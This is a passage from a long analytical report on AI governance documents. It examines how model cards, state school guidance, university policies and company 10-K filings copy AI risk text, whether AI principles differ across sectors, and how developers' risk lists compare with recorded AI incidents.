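Michael Power, a professor of accounting, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why inspections may not help much. Auditors can rarely examine all of an organisation's work, so they examine its systems for controlling that work. Organisations then learn to produce the records that auditors can check. Power called audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure people without establishing whether the work is any good. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is open to this criticism, but an auditor who tests a model's outputs on fresh cases largely avoids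 it, because Power was warning about audits of procedure.

### Ethics staff without authority

Ahlawat and her colleagues studied what happens inside companies that have already adopted AI principles. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Most were engineers or product managers.

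The interviewees could often measure a problem, but the product team decided whether to fix it. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and a release procedure, one scientist was called in three months before a major launch and told that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". At another company, the ethics staff added a fairness metric to the platform for testing product changes, but persuading anyone to act on it was a separate problem. Some interviewees couldn't measure problems properly. One participant's team had to write scripts to scrape data from their own company's product, because the product team didn't give them access to a version that behaved like the one customers used.

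Legal risk was the most effective way to change product teams' minds. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who says a regulation requires something can override any amount of executive displeasure. Arguments about product quality sometimes worked too, and a public scandal temporarily gave ethics staff more power. One manager said there was "virtually no way" forward for a fairness problem that carried no legal risk and whose solution would harm the product. Some teams had shifted so far towards compliance that explainability and users' control over the systems lacked resources, and work on problems affecting small groups of users was hard to justify.

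Still, authority inside a company can change. At some of the companies, an optional ethics review became a mandatory part of every release once senior leaders backed it, and reviewers there could require essential changes before launch.

The interviews are good evidence of how ethics staff experience their work, but weaker evidence of how the products turned out, since the researchers tested no products and heard only the ethics teams' side of each dispute. Technology companies in 2023 may also be a poor guide to hospitals and banks, where clinical committees and model validators can have authority that these interviewees lacked.

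Public regulators can also be short of power. None of the three that gave evidence to the human rights inquiry in February can approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. Stephenson said her commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which amounted to a 35% cut over ten years. Three weeks later Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the committee that much of the protection of people's rights "remains a question of enforcement quality", according to UK Parliament's transcript. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in Britain's safeguards for advanced AI, most of which are missing powers or duties, such as the power to stop a system and a duty to report incidents. Even a law with specific wording can be largely ignored, as New York City's rules on hiring software have been.

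But enforcement can't replace wording altogether. An inspector who strictly enforced the four-fifths rule on hospitals would pass the hospital that had a perfect ratio and many missed cases. The first gap on the committee's list, the lack of defined harms and acceptable risks, is a problem of wording. In Edelman's account, employers could decide what compliance meant because the law had left it vague. Ahlawat and her colleagues similarly recommend more specific standards for accuracy, fairness and explainability, especially in highly sensitive domains, together with real penalties. The enforcement view, stated carefully, favours text that an inspector can enforce, which is often what sector critics want. That view would be weaker if organisations under no outside pressure got better results simply by switching to a better checklist.

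### Where the three positions part

Sector critics, defenders of common principles and those who put enforcement first disagree on four questions that evidence could help settle.

1. **How much is copied?** Defenders of a common base want organisations to share headings and definitions. It would embarrass them if hospitals and banks also shared the same tests and examples, because then nobody would have specified anything. Extensive copying would also suit the idea that checklists are for display, although honest organisations have good reasons to copy too.
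2. **Do AI principles already differ by sector?** If they differ in the places where the sectors' failures differ, specification is already happening and the critics are attacking a problem that is partly solved. A difference in emphasis wouldn't be enough, since a hospital can write more about safety than a bank does without saying what to check.
3. **Do general lists capture the failures on record?** Nearly any failure will fit under some heading, so nominal coverage should be high whoever is right. The dispute between critics and defenders is about operational coverage. People who put enforcement first expect to find many cases in which the right item was on the list and nobody acted on it.
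4. **Does adapting a list to its setting change results?** Critics and defenders should both expect that it does, since each of them thinks the local detail matters. The enforcement view predicts little change unless somebody's authority changes as well. The most informative comparison would give similar organisations, under the same regulator, different lists and then count the faults that each group found and fixed.

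## How much AI risk text is copied

To find out whether organisations copy their AI risk documents, researchers have compared the texts of notes that developers publish with AI models, state guidance for American schools, university policies and the annual reports of American companies. The results range from near-total duplication to documents that have little in common except mentions of a few laws. Some of this variation is real, and some comes from how the researchers defined a copy.

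### Measuring text reuse

The simplest way to measure copying is to look for exact duplicates, texts that match character for character. A computer can do this for hundreds of thousands of documents, but it will miss a copy if one word has been changed.

Counting shared word sequences avoids that problem. A program breaks each text into every overlapping run of, for example, five words, and counts the runs that occur in both texts. Suppose a school policy reads "Schools must check AI tools for bias before students use them", and a hospital policy reads "Hospitals must check AI tools for bias before doctors use them". Each sentence has 11 words, and so seven runs of five. Three of those runs occur in both sentences, the first being "must check AI tools for". A researcher who counted only ten-word runs would find no match. Shorter runs catch more copying but also more coincidental matches,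 since many people have independently written "the use of artificial intelligence".

Neither method would notice if the hospital had written "Before clinicians rely on software, staff should test whether it treats some patients unfairly". To catch paraphrases, researchers use a language model that turns each sentence into a list of several hundred numbers, known as an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, *a* and *b*, is the cosine:

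cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the lists' matching entries. The denominator is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the embeddings had only two entries each, say (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine would be 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Two identical sentences have a cosine of 1.

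A high cosine similarity between two sentences doesn't prove that anybody copied. Two people who write about the same subject will produce fairly similar sentences, and "students may use AI" would probably score high against "students may not use AI". Researchers' counts also depend on the cut-off they choose for treating two sentences as the same.

### Blank forms and copied warnings

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models. Many models there come with a model card, a page that describes what the model does, how well it works and what its risks are. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. They found such sections in 64,116 cards, about 14%. Of those sections, 96% were exact duplicates of another.

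In 52,983 of the cards, the developer had left the default template in place, so the risk section contained only an unanswered request for details. Some others merely referred readers to another model's card. The blank forms are good evidence that developers neglect the risk section, which matters to people who think checklists fail for lack of enforcement, but they are very weak evidence that nearly every developer copies risk warnings from somebody else.

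That leaves 9,668 cards with some substance. Rao and colleagues removed duplicates and kept 2,672, so roughly 72% of the substantive cards repeated the text of another. They don't report this percentage, and it slightly understates how common shared text was, because they kept one card from each group of identical ones.

The paper raises the concern that risk reporting may have got worse since 2022, when 17% of cards had a risk section. The number of untouched templates grew enormously by 2024, but copying seems to have become less common among developers who wrote anything. In the October 2022 snapshot, only 367 cards with risk sections lacked any risk information, but only 322 cards were unique. The paper gives two totals for the cards with risk sections that year, 5,546 and 4,546. On either total, more than nine in ten of the substantive cards repeated another.

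Rao and colleagues suspect that many cards repeat each other because developers build new models from existing ones and keep the original's risk section. This is often reasonable. If someone trains a general language model further to summarise medical notes, the new model will probably still invent facts, so the old warning still applies. But the warning won't mention errors in drug doses, which may be the most important risk, because the people who wrote it weren't thinking about medical notes.

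The unique cards aren't always more informative. For example, Rao and colleagues extracted the risk that a model "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models", which could go on almost any card. Other risks are precise, such as trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). To merge risks that differed only in wording, the researchers required a spelling similarity score of at least 75 and a cosine similarity above 0.85. They then read the remaining risks and cut about a fifth of them, so the automatic methods were not enough on their own.

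More recent counts show that risk documentation on Hugging Face is still thin, though they don't measure copying. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) puts the median length of 1,247,149 model cards at 238 words. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined machine-readable records for about 98,000 models and found a safety risk assessment in 9.8% and technical limitations in 16.7%. No record stated an intended use, so the records probably miss what developers wrote in ordinary prose. Popular models do better. *Learning From the Best* (2026) sampled 18 popular cards and found that 12 had sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse.

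### School and university policies

American school guidance is a better test of copying than model cards, because a government department in each state had to decide what to publish. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compares documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico, which range from two to 408 pages.

Of the 36 documents, 28 cite TeachAI, an initiative that the education nonprofit Code.org helped launch. TeachAI publishes a toolkit with model guidance for schools. Wyoming used the toolkit's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Memon and colleagues counted 6,239 shared ten-word phrases across the documents, and 88 shared sentences with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, their cut-off for verbatim text.

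The larger number makes the copying seem more extensive than it is because the phrases overlap. A copied passage of 100 words contains 91 ten-word phrases, so fewer than 70 such passages could produce the whole count, in documents totaling 1,539 pages. A few states seem to have copied heavily, while the rest borrowed only a little.

The citations also show little overlap between states. Of the 328 sources cited, 219 appear in only one state's guidance. On average, two states shared about one in eight of the sources that either cited (a Jaccard similarity of 0.13), and neighbouring states were no more alike than distant ones. States cited one another 61 times, but the citing state said it had taken something specific in only eight of those cases, as when Wisconsin described material as "borrowed from" Washington. Washington's guidance is among the most cited, and Memon discloses that he helped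 write it.

The states resemble one another much more in their choice of topics. Data privacy, academic integrity and algorithmic bias each appear in 35 of the 36 documents. Memon and colleagues also tested whether states write about the groups that are large in their own populations, and mostly found no sign that they do. The median rural share of the population was 16.6% in states whose guidance mentions rural or underserved schools and 28.1% in states whose guidance doesn't. Tailoring would produce the opposite pattern, although the gap could be chance. Mentions of English learners and of students with disabilities didn't track the size of those groups either.

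Tribal communities were the exception. States that address them had a median Native enrolment of 10.3%, compared with 0.4% in other states. But only five states address them, and Alaska isn't one of them, even though Native students make up an unusually large share of its enrolment.

With 36 documents, a test like this can easily miss a moderate relationship, so the results don't show that states ignored their own circumstances. The researchers also recorded only nominal coverage, meaning whether a document mentions a topic, so one sentence on bias counts the same as a chapter.

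A university can have both a general AI policy and specialised ones. Manikonda and Outlaw (2026), in *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?*, gathered AI policies from 130 American research universities and found eight business schools with policies of their own. Elsewhere, a finance lecturer who wants to know whether students may use AI to build a valuation model has only the university's general rules, at least in writing. An organisation that never writes a specific policy reuses the general one completely, but text comparisons won't detect this because there is no second text to compare.

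Manikonda and Outlaw computed the cosine similarity between the business school's policy and its university's for each of the eight pairs. The scores averaged 0.767 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.99. They conclude that the schools' policies differ from the universities' except at Berkeley and Northwestern. The business schools wrote more about tools and teaching, while the universities wrote more about data security and procurement.

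The 0.767 score is hard to interpret, though, because Manikonda and Outlaw don't report how similar two unrelated universities' policies are. If unrelated policies typically score 0.7, a business school's policy is barely closer to its own university's than to another university's, but if they score 0.3, it is much closer. A single score for a whole policy also can't show which parts match. A business school could sensibly copy its university's rules on confidential data word for word and write its own rules on coursework.

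### AI warnings in company reports

Companies with shares traded in the United States must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including a section on their most significant risks. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these reports for AI-related terms. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% in the reports for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024, with most of the growth coming after 2022. The law firm White & Case, in *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors*, says that such warnings expanded substantially again the following year.

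In the 2024 reports, 26% of companies named AI as a risk but didn't mention it in the description of their business. Only 7% did the reverse. Some companies may have added a warning because everybody else had one. But a company can also face risks from AI that it doesn't use. The energy technology firm Baker Hughes, for example, warned that attackers were using AI to improve their cyberattacks. The business section also covers a company's main operations, so a bank that uses a chatbot for its internal help desk would have little reason to mention it there. And the SEC had been warning companies not to exaggerate their use of AI, which may have made some of them cautious.

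The study's best-known conclusion, that much of the wording is generic, is based on 444 sentences from 50 companies, not on all 30,000 filings. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read sentences from three groups: the ten largest listed technology firms, 20 companies picked at random, and 20 picked at random from those that first mentioned AI as a risk in 2024 and did not mention it as part of their business. They call broad boilerplate common in all three groups, but acknowledge that they had no systematic way of measuring it. They may well be right. Meta, for example, told its investors that there are "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI", a statement so general that it is hard to dispute or use. The consultancy Cognizant was more concrete, saying that testing new AI applications for accuracy, security and bias is costly enough to affect its profit margins.

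Generic wording isn't necessarily copied. A company's lawyers can write an original sentence that contains almost no information, and finding copies would require phrase counts like those Memon and colleagues ran on the school documents. Deo (2026) found in *AI Disclosure in 10-K Filings* that the language companies use about AI differs by industry and changes over time, which is some evidence against wholesale copying across the economy. Companies could still be copying others in their own industry.

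According to the law firm Pomerantz (2026), risk warnings can protect a company from fraud claims over its forecasts under American securities law, but only if they are meaningful and identify important factors that could make results differ from the forecasts. Boilerplate isn't enough, so a company that copies a vague warning may get less legal protection than it expects.

### Why organisations copy

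The three causes of isomorphism that DiMaggio and Powell proposed could all produce these resemblances. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) describes each cause in more detail. Outside pressure can come from the law or from a customer that buys only from suppliers with a particular certificate. Organisations that imitate others under uncertainty tend to copy those that look successful or prestigious. Professional norms spread because people with similar training take the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next.

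All three probably affected the school guidance. Student privacy law applies to schools in every state, and 29 of the documents cite FERPA, the main federal statute. Departments that had never written an AI policy could look to Washington, which published early. Professional associations were also influential, and 20 documents cite ISTE, an association for educators who use technology. A reprint of the 1983 paper, DiMaggio and Powell (2000), *The iron cage revisited*, notes that people paradoxically make their organisations more alike while trying to change them, which fits the school guidance.

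Some copying has more ordinary causes than conformity. Somebody who leaves a model card template blank probably just wants to upload the model. Lack of staff matters too. Memon and colleagues point out that state education departments turned to outside organisations for help with remote teaching during the pandemic, and AI guidance may have posed the same problem. Two departments could also produce similar texts without copying if they asked the same chatbot for a draft. Eleven of the 36 school documents disclose some use of AI in their preparation, and neither phrase counts nor cosines can distinguish similarity due to a shared chatbot from similarity due to copying.

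Isomorphism is also hard to test, because researchers still disagree about what has to become similar and how to measure it, Boxenbaum and Jonsson report. A 1987 study of American schools found more similarity at higher levels of administration than at lower ones, which were closer to the teaching. A study of British public bodies found that most complied with outside pressure but had converged much less on common practices. If AI documents follow the same pattern, the principles at the top of an organisation would look alike almost everywhere, but the instructions staff use could differ a great deal.

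Conversely, an organisation could have a respectable document and change nothing in practice. Sociologists call this decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who introduced the idea in 1977, argued that organisations adopt the structures others expect of them while working as before, especially when the expected structure would make the work less efficient. This depends on outsiders taking the organisation at its word, so organisations that decouple tend to avoid close inspection. Two hospitals with identical AI policies might therefore treat patients quite differently. Text comparisons are evidence of how people wrote the documents, but only weak evidence of what anyone did afterwards.

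### When copying does no harm

The safest things to copy are statements that are equally true for the copier and the original author. FERPA imposes the same duties on schools in Ohio and Oregon, so a state that rewrote them in its own words would gain nothing and might get them wrong. The same applies to shared definitions and to the known weaknesses of a model that many developers have built on.

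Copying is riskier when the text states local facts, such as who reviews a tool before staff use it, which patients appear in its training data or how often someone checks for errors. A hospital that copied another's sentence about quarterly testing might have nobody to do the tests. Good templates leave such details blank. Alabama's guidance gives school districts a passage about keeping a register of AI risks, with a space for the district's name and an instruction to record the people responsible for reducing each risk. A district that copied the passage word for word would still have to work out who those people are.

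Copied documents also leave out whatever the original left out. Half of the school documents discuss deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI), and 22% discuss AI companion apps. Most of these documents came out or changed in 2026. A state that copied a 2023 template and never revised it would probably have missed both topics, even if the template was carefully written for its time.

### Copying between sectors

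None of these studies directly tests whether hospitals, banks and employers all use the same text, as critics of general AI principles think. The school and university studies stay within education. Model cards mostly describe language models, and Rao and colleagues sorted them by type of risk, not by the industry using the model. The company reports cover every industry, but the researchers didn't measure how much wording companies share. Comparisons between two sectors are rare. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (2025) compares the topics covered in newsroom and university policies, but doesn't trace sentences from one to the other.

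There are a few signs of text or ideas crossing between sectors. Alabama's template has districts record AI systems that don't comply with the NIST framework. That framework is voluntary and sets no threshold for acceptable risk, so it's unclear what a school would have to find before recording a system as non-compliant. But this is only one example, and no AI-specific framework appears in more than eight of the 36 school documents. This suggests that general AI frameworks reach schools less often than critics might expect, at least by name.

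A proper study of copying would collect the checklists that hospitals, lenders and recruiters give their staff, along with the general frameworks those checklists might draw on. Researchers would set aside quotations from law and standard definitions, then count the remaining phrases and near-identical sentences that appear in more than one sector. They would need to look separately at instructions to run a particular test, because copying matters most there.

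Memon and colleagues' counts of shared phrases show which documents overlap but not who borrowed from whom, so the documents' dates would also be important. A hospital and a bank with the same sentence may both have taken it from NIST.

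## Whether AI principles differ between sectors

Organisations can agree on AI principles without copying each other's text. Simon (2023) reported in *Uncovering Similarities in News Organisations’ AI Guidelines* that 52 news publishers regulate AI in much the same way but differ more in how they structure and word their guidelines. Organisations can also use the same word for different principles. A recruiter and a lender can both promise fairness, but the recruiter might mean similar selection rates while the lender means equal terms for people equally able to repay.

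Researchers comparing principles across sectors read the documents and record which principles each one mentions, because counting shared phrases would miss both the publishers' agreement and the difference between the recruiter and the lender.

### Early surveys

In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena surveyed 84 documents on AI ethics and found that five principles each appeared in more than half of them: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy. They suggested that organisations were converging on these five.

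The agreement partly depended on broad headings. Guy, Cox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The fragmentation of responsible AI* that the heading for justice and fairness covered more than a dozen terms, including diversity, accessibility and redress. A document that promised accessible software and one that promised a way to appeal against decisions both counted as endorsing the same principle.

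Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, looked for differences as well as agreement. They scored 112 documents published between 2016 and mid-2019 on 25 topics, marking each topic as absent (0), mentioned in passing (1) or discussed substantively (2). They also found some topics prominent in all sectors, including transparency, privacy, and bias and fairness. But documents from governments and intergovernmental bodies covered 16.6 topics on average, compared with 15.5 for non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and 12 for companies. Governments wrote more about unemployment and economic growth, and NGOs wrote more about accountability and misinformation. Companies tended to stress problems that seem to have technical fixes, such as algorithmic bias.

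Company documents were also much shorter, averaging 14 pages, compared with 39 for governments and 46 for NGOs, which could explain some of the gap. Companies discussed the topics they did cover in roughly as much depth as everyone else.

"Sector" in this study means a type of organisation, not an industry. A private hospital and a bank would both belong to the private sector, so the study can't show whether their principles differ. Schiff and colleagues also left out documents on a single use of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those are probably the most likely to discuss how AI fails in a particular industry.

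### Eight sectors in Britain

Guy and colleagues come closer to comparing industries. They collected 80 documents, current in May 2024, from 66 organisations that influence AI policy and practice in Britain, and sorted them into eight sectors: government, health, higher education, law, media, technology, research and professional bodies, and multinational companies outside technology. Two researchers read the documents and settled on 31 principles, staying close to the documents' own words. Only 11 of the 31 appear in more than half of the documents. Transparency is the most common, in 61 documents, and workforce displacement the least common, in four.

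The table covers six of the sectors and eight of the principles. It gives the number of documents in each sector that mention each principle, with the size of each sector in brackets.

| Principle | Government (16) | Health (4) | Higher education (15) | Law (6) | Multinationals outside technology (10) | Technology (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 12 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Transparency | 14 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
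| Fairness | 13 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Bias or discrimination | 8 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Safety | 13 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 6 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Lawfulness | 11 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Human rights | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Privacy is the only principle that more than half of the documents mention in each of the eight sectors. Some differences are unsurprising, such as every document from the legal sector mentioning lawfulness. Government documents strongly emphasise human rights, but those from multinationals outside technology don't mention them and favour terms from corporate risk management, such as security and governance.

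Critics of general principles would want sectors' principles to differ where their failures differ, but these documents show little sign of that. Only one of the four health documents mentions accuracy, and none mentions reliability or robustness, though a diagnostic tool that is often wrong is an obvious failure for a hospital. Only two of the six legal documents mention accuracy, though lawyers have repeatedly filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot made up. A document could still address wrong answers under another heading, such as safety, which three of the health documents mention.

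Factors other than sector could explain the differences in the table. All the university documents came out after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, while six of the 16 technology documents are older. Across the whole collection, accuracy, lawfulness and misuse became more common after 2022. The documents also address different readers. Thirteen of the 15 in higher education are for the institution's own members, which may be why only one of them mentions stakeholders, compared with 15 of the 16 government documents.

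Apparent differences between sectors also depend on how a survey groups related terms. Technology documents mention fairness more often than bias or discrimination, and university documents do the reverse, so the two sectors seem to have different priorities. If a survey put these terms under one broad heading, as Jobin and her colleagues did, it would count at least 69% of the technology documents and at least 67% of the university ones, and much of the difference could disappear. The convergence in the early surveys and the fragmentation that Guy and colleagues describe therefore partly result from different ways of counting.

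Guy and colleagues also had too few documents to test for statistical significance, and in health a single document changes the share by 25 percentage points. When a third researcher recoded 13 documents, the results matched the originals 73% of the time. If that figure covers every yes-or-no decision, the agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two people who ticked principles at random, at the study's average rate of about 41%, would agree about 52% of the time.

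The collection has no finance or recruitment sector. It could include only organisations that had published something. Guy and colleagues checked leading British media outlets and found that only the BBC had done so. Some law firms just endorsed a document from the competition regulator.

### Fourteen industries, loosely defined

Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) cover finance, health care and twelve other industries in *Generative AI and LLMs in Industry*. They analysed 160 texts that they call guidelines and policy statements, but many are neither. If a company had no official guideline, they used other pages from its website or, failing that, press interviews with its leaders.

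Judging by their titles, only about two of the ten finance entries set out principles for using AI. The others include a news story about the Japanese bank Mizuho letting 45,000 employees use generative AI, and a piece on how AI will shape the future of banking. The entry for the Brazilian advertising agency DPZ&T has a title about Domino's, the pizza chain, whose stock ticker is DPZ.

Jiao and colleagues counted words in these texts, and also used a standard method that gives most weight to words common in one text and rare in the rest. The finance texts contain "market" 133 times and "investment" 120 times, and the health care texts contain "patient" 109 times. These counts mostly show that finance and health care companies write about their own business. The weighting method will find distinctive words in any collection of texts from different industries, whether or not the industries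 have different principles.

Some evidence on finance comes from the AI Company Data Initiative, which gathers information on how companies govern AI. According to Thomson Reuters, financial, communications and IT companies are more likely than others to have a team for responsible AI. But that is a difference in staffing, and the teams could all use the same list of principles.

### One industry, 52 newsrooms

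Studying a single industry removes many of these problems. Becker, Simon and Crum (2025), in *Policies in Parallel*, the finished version of the newsroom study, compared guidelines from 52 news organisations in 12 countries, mostly in Western Europe and North America. For almost two-thirds of the features they recorded, more than 60% of the guidelines were alike. Transparency appears in 47 of the guidelines and human supervision of AI in 44. Earlier research had found much less similarity in newsrooms' rules on social media.

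Becker and colleagues explain the resemblance between publishers' AI guidelines by isomorphism, the tendency of organizations to become alike. Publishers were unsure what to do after the release of ChatGPT. Consistent with this, Tess Jeffers, head of newsroom AI at the *Wall Street Journal*, told *Columbia Journalism Review* that very few guidelines existed when her paper drafted its policy in 2023, and that *Wired*'s early guidelines had motivated them.

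The guidelines still vary within the industry. Thirty of the 39 from commercial publishers list both permitted and prohibited uses of AI, but only four of the 13 from public broadcasters and other public-interest bodies do. Source protection comes up mainly in Scandinavian guidelines, and algorithmic bias comes up most in those from Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland. These national differences could easily be chance, because there are only a handful of guidelines from each country. In practice, Reuters, the BBC and *The Guardian* also use AI in different ways that appear to reflect, among other things, how each is funded, according to *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths for its use* (2026).

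Becker and colleagues' sample probably makes newsrooms look more organised than they are. They approached 207 organisations, and 127 never replied. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* describes newsrooms where journalists use tools like ChatGPT with no formal policy.

Source protection is the closest these documents come to a principle specific to journalism. A reporter who pastes an interview with a whistleblower into a chatbot may expose the whistleblower to the company that runs it. Only 28 of the 52 guidelines mention protecting sources, but some of those give reporters a specific rule, such as keeping confidential or unpublished material off AI platforms. A reporter would struggle to work out such a rule from the OECD's five principles.

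Newsroom guidelines give less detail on the principles they share with other sectors. Of the 47 guidelines that mention transparency, 39 don't specify how to tell readers that a story involved AI. Only four of the 52 mention any means of enforcement. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a review by a research centre on news and technology, concludes that such policies are poorly equipped to handle subtle biases in tools bought from outside suppliers.

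### What a shared word can hide

A count of the documents that mention a principle does not show how thoroughly they cover it. Schiff and colleagues used a finer scale than yes or no, but a single clear sentence in a short document could still earn the top score. They also considered recording whether organisations planned to monitor or evaluate their systems, but gave up because many of these practical details were missing or too vague to code reliably.

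Documents can also use the same word to mean different things. *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) analysed the vocabulary of 436 charters and manifestos and found three broad strands: technical, regulatory, and innovation and business. These strands reflect the documents' purposes more than their industries. An engineer who promises transparency might mean a method for explaining a model's output, while a regulator might mean a duty to publish records. Gornet and colleagues add that people may understand privacy and fairness differently in the EU and in China.

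*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports that even within one multinational, business units interpreted the same group-wide guidance differently and struggled to put its abstract principles into practice.

A yes-or-no record of human oversight can leave out a lot. According to Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice*, 40% of companies in the AI Company Data Initiative report that a board or committee oversees AI, but only 12.4% have a policy to ensure that a human oversees the AI systems themselves. Even policies that do require human oversight of a system can differ a great deal. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* defines human oversight the same way for newsrooms and universities, as a person critically reviewing what the AI produces and nobody relying on it fully. That definition would fit both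 an editor checking a headline and a lecturer checking a grade.

A newsroom leader quoted by Columbia Journalism Review describes a core principle that "nothing gets published without human oversight". The newsroom also holds journalists responsible for every word they publish. But the principle doesn't specify who reviews an article that AI helped produce, or whether that person can hold it back when the editor wants to publish it.

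Suppose a hospital writes this policy for the tool that ranks its patients for follow-up calls. The duty nurse may move any patient up the list without asking, but only a doctor may move a patient down. The software records every change. If nurses move more than one patient in 20 up the list in any week, the head of clinical safety must suspend the tool and investigate.

A researcher would record "human oversight: yes" for both the hospital and the news organisation. But if the hospital's tool puts a man with chest pain near the bottom of the queue, a nurse who notices knows she can move him up, and a named person has to act if this keeps happening. A sub-editor who spots an invented quotation in an AI-written summary may have to guess whether she can stop its publication.

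The hospital's policy also has a gap, because the nurse may have time to read only the first 30 names on a list of 300. She would then never see the man with chest pain, and the record would make the tool look reliable because she rarely overruled it. To catch this, the policy would also have to require someone to check a random sample from the bottom of the list every week.

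## How risk lists compare with recorded AI incidents

Even an original checklist that suits its industry well can omit the most common failures. To find such gaps, researchers have compared lists of AI risks with records of AI failures and with experts' opinions about which sectors are most exposed. Most of these comparisons measure how much attention people pay to each kind of harm, which is only a rough guide to whether a list would help prevent that harm.

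### Developers, researchers and the news

Rao and colleagues, who found many duplicate model cards, also compared the risks on the cards with 967 researcher-described risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository and all 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. They sorted all three collections into the repository's seven domains.

| Domain | Developers' model cards | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
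|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | – | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | – | 24% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

In the researchers' column, the two domains without a figure share the remaining 40% or so.

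Developers wrote mostly about biased or offensive output and about models that perform badly. These two domains also account for about half of the incidents, so these concerns are warranted. But developers wrote very little about misuse, which makes up more than a fifth of incidents. Most of those cases involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, such as the deepfake videos that scammers used to take thousands of dollars from immigrants to Canada.

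Researchers paid much more attention than developers to misuse, and also to harms to society and the environment, which are rare among the incidents. Rao and colleagues call this focus forward-looking because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news. That explanation is plausible, but Rao and colleagues treat the difference as a blind spot when incidents outnumber the risks on a list and as foresight when the risks outnumber the incidents, so the comparison could never show that researchers worry too much about something.

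The language model GPT-4o did most of the sorting. Rao and colleagues ran it three times on each item and kept a category only if it came up at least twice. It agreed with their labels on 84% of a sample of 50 risks. On the MIT repository, it matched the curators' hand labels 83% of the time. Rao and colleagues don't give a separate error rate for incidents.

The errors matter because the researchers' shares in the table come from the curators' labels, while the incidents' shares come from GPT-4o. When Rao and colleagues tested the model on the repository, it wrongly put 32 of the 967 risks, or about 3%, under malicious use. Such errors could explain some of the gap between the 17% of researchers' risks and the 22% of incidents in that domain, but the gap between developers' 4% and incidents' 22% is far too large for them to explain. Rao and colleagues also note that some of the errors are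 debatable, because a risk can belong in more than one domain.

A difference in shares doesn't prove that a list has a gap, though. A list needs to cover fraud only once, however often it happens, and the developer of a bird-identification model has no reason to mention scams. How a card describes a risk matters more than how often the risk comes up. For one text-to-video model, Rao and colleagues extracted the risk "outputs realistic faces". This nominally covers deepfake scams, but they consider it too vague to help anyone prevent one.

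### Whether companies had warned of the harm

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, matching each incident to the risk warnings that the company involved filed with the American securities regulator. It covers 1,901 incidents since 2016 for which the company's filings were available from both before and after the event. A language model assigned each incident and each warning to one of the repository's 24 narrower risk types, and its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100.

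In 44.5% of the incidents, the company warned of that type of risk both before and after the event. In 50%, it gave no such warning at either time. In most of the rest, it added the warning only afterwards.

Companies had warned of the relevant risk in their filings in 67% of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2% of cases of harm to society, such as damage to public information or democratic processes. Alphabet's filings, for example, covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to its search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Allmendinger and colleagues say this is because the law requires companies to disclose the risks that would matter to an investor, and harm to outsiders often costs the company nothing.

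The share of incidents that companies had missed depended on how broad the categories were. It was half with the 24 risk types, 42% with the seven broad domains, and 26% if a warning about any harm from AI counted. Judging the same warnings against broader headings can therefore improve a company's nominal coverage a good deal.

Independent coders checked 94 matches between a company's warning and an incident, and confirmed that the warning described the harm in 89 of them. Allmendinger and colleagues report that almost half of these valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Only 1% of the incidents led the company to add something specific to its next filing. These filings are written for investors, however, and a company may give its engineers a much better list of risks.

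### Federal documents and experts' ratings

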